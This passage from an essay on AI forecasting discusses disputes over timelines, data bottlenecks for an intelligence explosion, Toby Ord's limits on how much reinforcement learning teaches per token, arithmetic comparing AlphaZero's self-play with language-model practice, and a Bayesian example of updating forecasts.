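Not everyone has shortened their timelines as much as Lifland and colleagues. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Ramez Naam is more sceptical. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour tasks with clear results, and that OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI show it managing much shorter tasks in real work. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* implies.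 If Naam is right, forecasters are measuring the kind of work that training loops improve most and assuming that other work will improve as quickly.

Asking a wider group of experts may not settle the matter. Aschenbrenner recalls that in 2021 professional forecasters predicted how AI would score a year later on MATH, a set of school competition problems. The best score rose from about 5 to 50 per cent, well above the top of their range, and the typical machine-learning researcher had expected less progress than the forecasters. This is a single example, chosen by somebody arguing for short timelines, but it involves the kind of checkable task on which RL later did well.

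### Would missing data slow things down?

If AI takes over AI research, some people expect an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one so quickly that AI becomes superhuman at nearly everything within a year or so. Tom Davidson, Tom Reed and Dwarkesh Patel disagree about whether the necessary training data would exist.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that most valuable work has left no record to practise on. Programming is an exception because the code is the work. What people have written about running a company or designing a drone is mostly description and advice. Reed compares learning from this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. A more efficient learner wouldn't help much, since even a thousandfold improvement is useless if there is nothing to learn from.

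Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because an AI in a data centre would have no way to tell whether it was getting better at the real task. For example, maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. Markets are even harder, because nobody knows what customers will want until they have something to choose from. Reed still expects superintelligence eventually, but only after companies have used AI throughout the economy and learned from the results.

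Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Davidson, replies that this confuses a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm produced networks that mastered each game. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind language models, to process text, and it now also works for images, sound and robot control. Davidson expects AI researchers in a data centre to invent an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does. They could develop it on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, such as specialised accounting software or a video game. The algorithm could then learn real jobs from a modest amount of new data.

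AlphaZero alone is weak evidence for this, because its three games have much in common and its designers still adapted it to each one. The transformer is a better example. Neither shows that AI can discover an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person, but people prove that learning that efficiently is possible.

Gathering the data might not take long if everybody cooperated. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job after four months. Companies might refuse to share such data, though Davidson expects competition to weaken their resistance. Reed was much less hopeful in an interview with Transformer. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and more time to learn how to use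 this new kind of data. Such delays could add several years to the process.

Davidson accepts that problems with data would slow an intelligence explosion. Today's models understand current AI techniques partly because people have written millions of pages about those techniques, but nobody will have written about techniques that AI has just invented. Training data will also be harder to improve once models surpass the experts who now help to produce it. But Davidson would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time an intelligence explosion takes, and thinks the explosion would still accelerate.

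Suppose successive generations of AI would take 12, 6 and 3 months to build without the data problem. If the data problem makes each take 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still speeds up. This depends on the percentage delay staying about the same. If the data problem instead doubled the time for the second generation and quadrupled it for the third, all three would take 12 months and progress would no longer speed up. Davidson gives reasons to expect a constant percentage delay, but nobody has been able to measure it.

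Patel (2026) takes a position between the other two. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. Larger models learn more from each example, but even an infinitely large one would reduce the data needed only about tenfold, according to a well-known formula for how language models improve with size. Patel adds that each new skill takes hundreds of human experts to write examples and grading rules, and that RL may then need hundreds or thousands of attempts at every task.

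Yet Patel doesn't think this inefficiency prevents AI from automating a lot of work. Training a human programmer on every public software project would be absurd, but an AI developer can train a model this way once and use it in billions of conversations. For less predictable work, AI companies are counting on automated researchers to find a better way to learn. Patel's essay leaves open whether AI that learns so inefficiently can find one.

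That question matters more than whether today's networks transfer well between fields. All three agree that they mostly don't. Davidson also concedes that missing data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, before any intelligence explosion begins. RL still generalises poorly, so developers may need to build practice material for most parts of a researcher's job.

### How little a long attempt teaches

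Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has a different reason to expect slow progress. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much a model can learn from each token in pre-training and in RL. A model that chooses among 100,000 possible tokens can learn at most about 16 bits when it sees the right one. Late in pre-training, it can already predict most of the text, so Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits.

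In RL on pass-or-fail tasks, the model may write for hours before it gets a single result. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in that result is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when *p* is one half. At a success rate of 2 per cent it is 0.14 bits, and at 99 per cent it is 0.08, so making a model very reliable is also slow. With attempts of 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token. Ord estimates that tasks which take a person an hour and a half might need a million tokens, which brings the limit down to a millionth of a bit.

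These are upper limits on the information available, and some bits are far more useful than others. Learning whether a program works, for example, is more useful than learning how a stranger worded an online comment. Developers can also give partial credit, as Explorer-Zero did for household chores. Ord acknowledges all this, and that RL has clearly worked well. He thinks it works by teaching narrow skills in great depth. When DeepMind trained a single system on several Atari games, learning one game usually made it worse at learning another. Ord therefore expects RL to produce fewer unplanned abilities than pre-training did.

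Absolute Zero improved at mathematics by training on Python puzzles, which is some evidence against this, though both kinds of task have definite answers. The one-bit limit also applies only to learning from a single result at the end. AlphaZero had a target for every move, and the learner in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* received the right answer after every byte. A self-generated loop can therefore avoid the limit if it gets frequent, reliable feedback, but nobody yet knows how to provide that for most office work.

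In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord finds from OpenAI's published results that giving a reasoning model 100 times as much computation per answer improved it about as much as 10,000 times as much RL training. Developers could multiply RL budgets quickly because they started small, but Ord expects further increases on that scale to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on RL and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The ratio also comes from a few models from one company, so better algorithms could change it.

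### Matching AlphaZero's practice

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. Suppose 10,000 copies of a language model work around the clock on tasks that take eight hours each. To complete 44 million tasks, each copy would have to do 4,400, which would take 35,200 hours, or about four years. Finishing in nine hours would take about 39 million copies.

Forecasts that use the loop depend heavily on assumptions about how fast AI works and how many copies run. An "eight-hour task" usually means one that takes a person eight hours, and AI may be much faster. *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times, reports that research tasks that take people hours can take AI around 30 minutes. Developers could also run more copies. *AI 2027* describes a scenario with 200,000 copies of an AI called Agent-3.

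| Copies | Time per attempt | Time for 44 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 hours | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 30 minutes | 3 months |
| 200,000 | 8 hours | 10 weeks |
| 200,000 | 30 minutes | 5 days |

Faster models don't reduce the time spent waiting for real-world results. If each attempt includes a 30-day experiment, 10,000 copies of a model would need about 360 years to make 44 million attempts. Running that many copies also takes computing power that a company could otherwise use to serve paying customers or train its next model.

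A language model may not need as many attempts as AlphaZero's 44 million games, because it doesn't start from random weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made its large gains in competition mathematics with 5.3 million attempts, about an eighth as many.

In other ways the comparison makes training a general system look too easy. If a chess game lasts 80 moves, counting both sides, AlphaZero's games contained about 3.5 billion positions, and the search could supply a separate target for each one. Forty-four million pass-or-fail results contain at most 44 million bits. At Ord's rate of 3 bits per token, pre-training could provide that much information with about 15 million tokens of text, roughly a millionth of Llama 3's training text. AlphaZero's games were also all chess, while a general system would have to divide its practice among thousands of kinds of work.

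The time general self-training would take depends less on the number of attempts than on how much the model learns from each one, how much of that learning carries over to other tasks, and whether the task can run faster than real time.

### How far a result should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a new experiment should matter. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that, within a few years, self-generated training will make AI much better at open-ended work such as legal advice. Call this belief *H*. If a result *E* has probability *a* when *H* is true and *b* when it is false, the new probability is

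P(*H* | *E*) = 0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*).

The likelihoods here are only illustrative. The first example is a new system that teaches itself to solve programming puzzles. This result is very likely if *H* is true, say 0.9, but also fairly likely if *H* is false, say 0.7, because self-training could work on puzzles and nowhere else. The probability of *H* rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.49), or about 36 per cent.

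Suppose that a model practises only on checkable tasks and then gives much better legal advice, according to lawyers who don't know which model wrote it. If *H* is true, the probability of this result is perhaps 0.5, because the experiment might still fail. If *H* is false, it is perhaps 0.1. The probability of *H* then rises to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.07), or about 68 per cent.

The second result is less likely than the first whether or not *H* is true. But it is stronger evidence, because it is five times as likely if *H* is true as if *H* is false, while the ratio for the puzzles is only about 1.3. Six or seven independent successes on puzzles would have the same effect. Real experiments are far from independent, because many use similar methods and the same few families of models.

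With the same likelihoods, a failed transfer experiment would lower the probability of *H* from 30 to about 19 per cent. This applies only if somebody runs a good test and it fails, not if nobody has run one.

Even strong evidence for *H* might not change a timeline much. Suppose the same person gives AGI by 2030 a 70 per cent chance if *H* is true and 50 per cent if it is false, since automated research could produce AGI without self-training. The overall forecast starts at 56 per cent. The puzzle result raises it to 57 per cent, and the legal advice result to 64 per cent. If the person instead gave AGI by 2030 a 10 per cent chance without *H*, the same two results would raise the forecast from 28 per cent to 31 and 51 per cent respectively.
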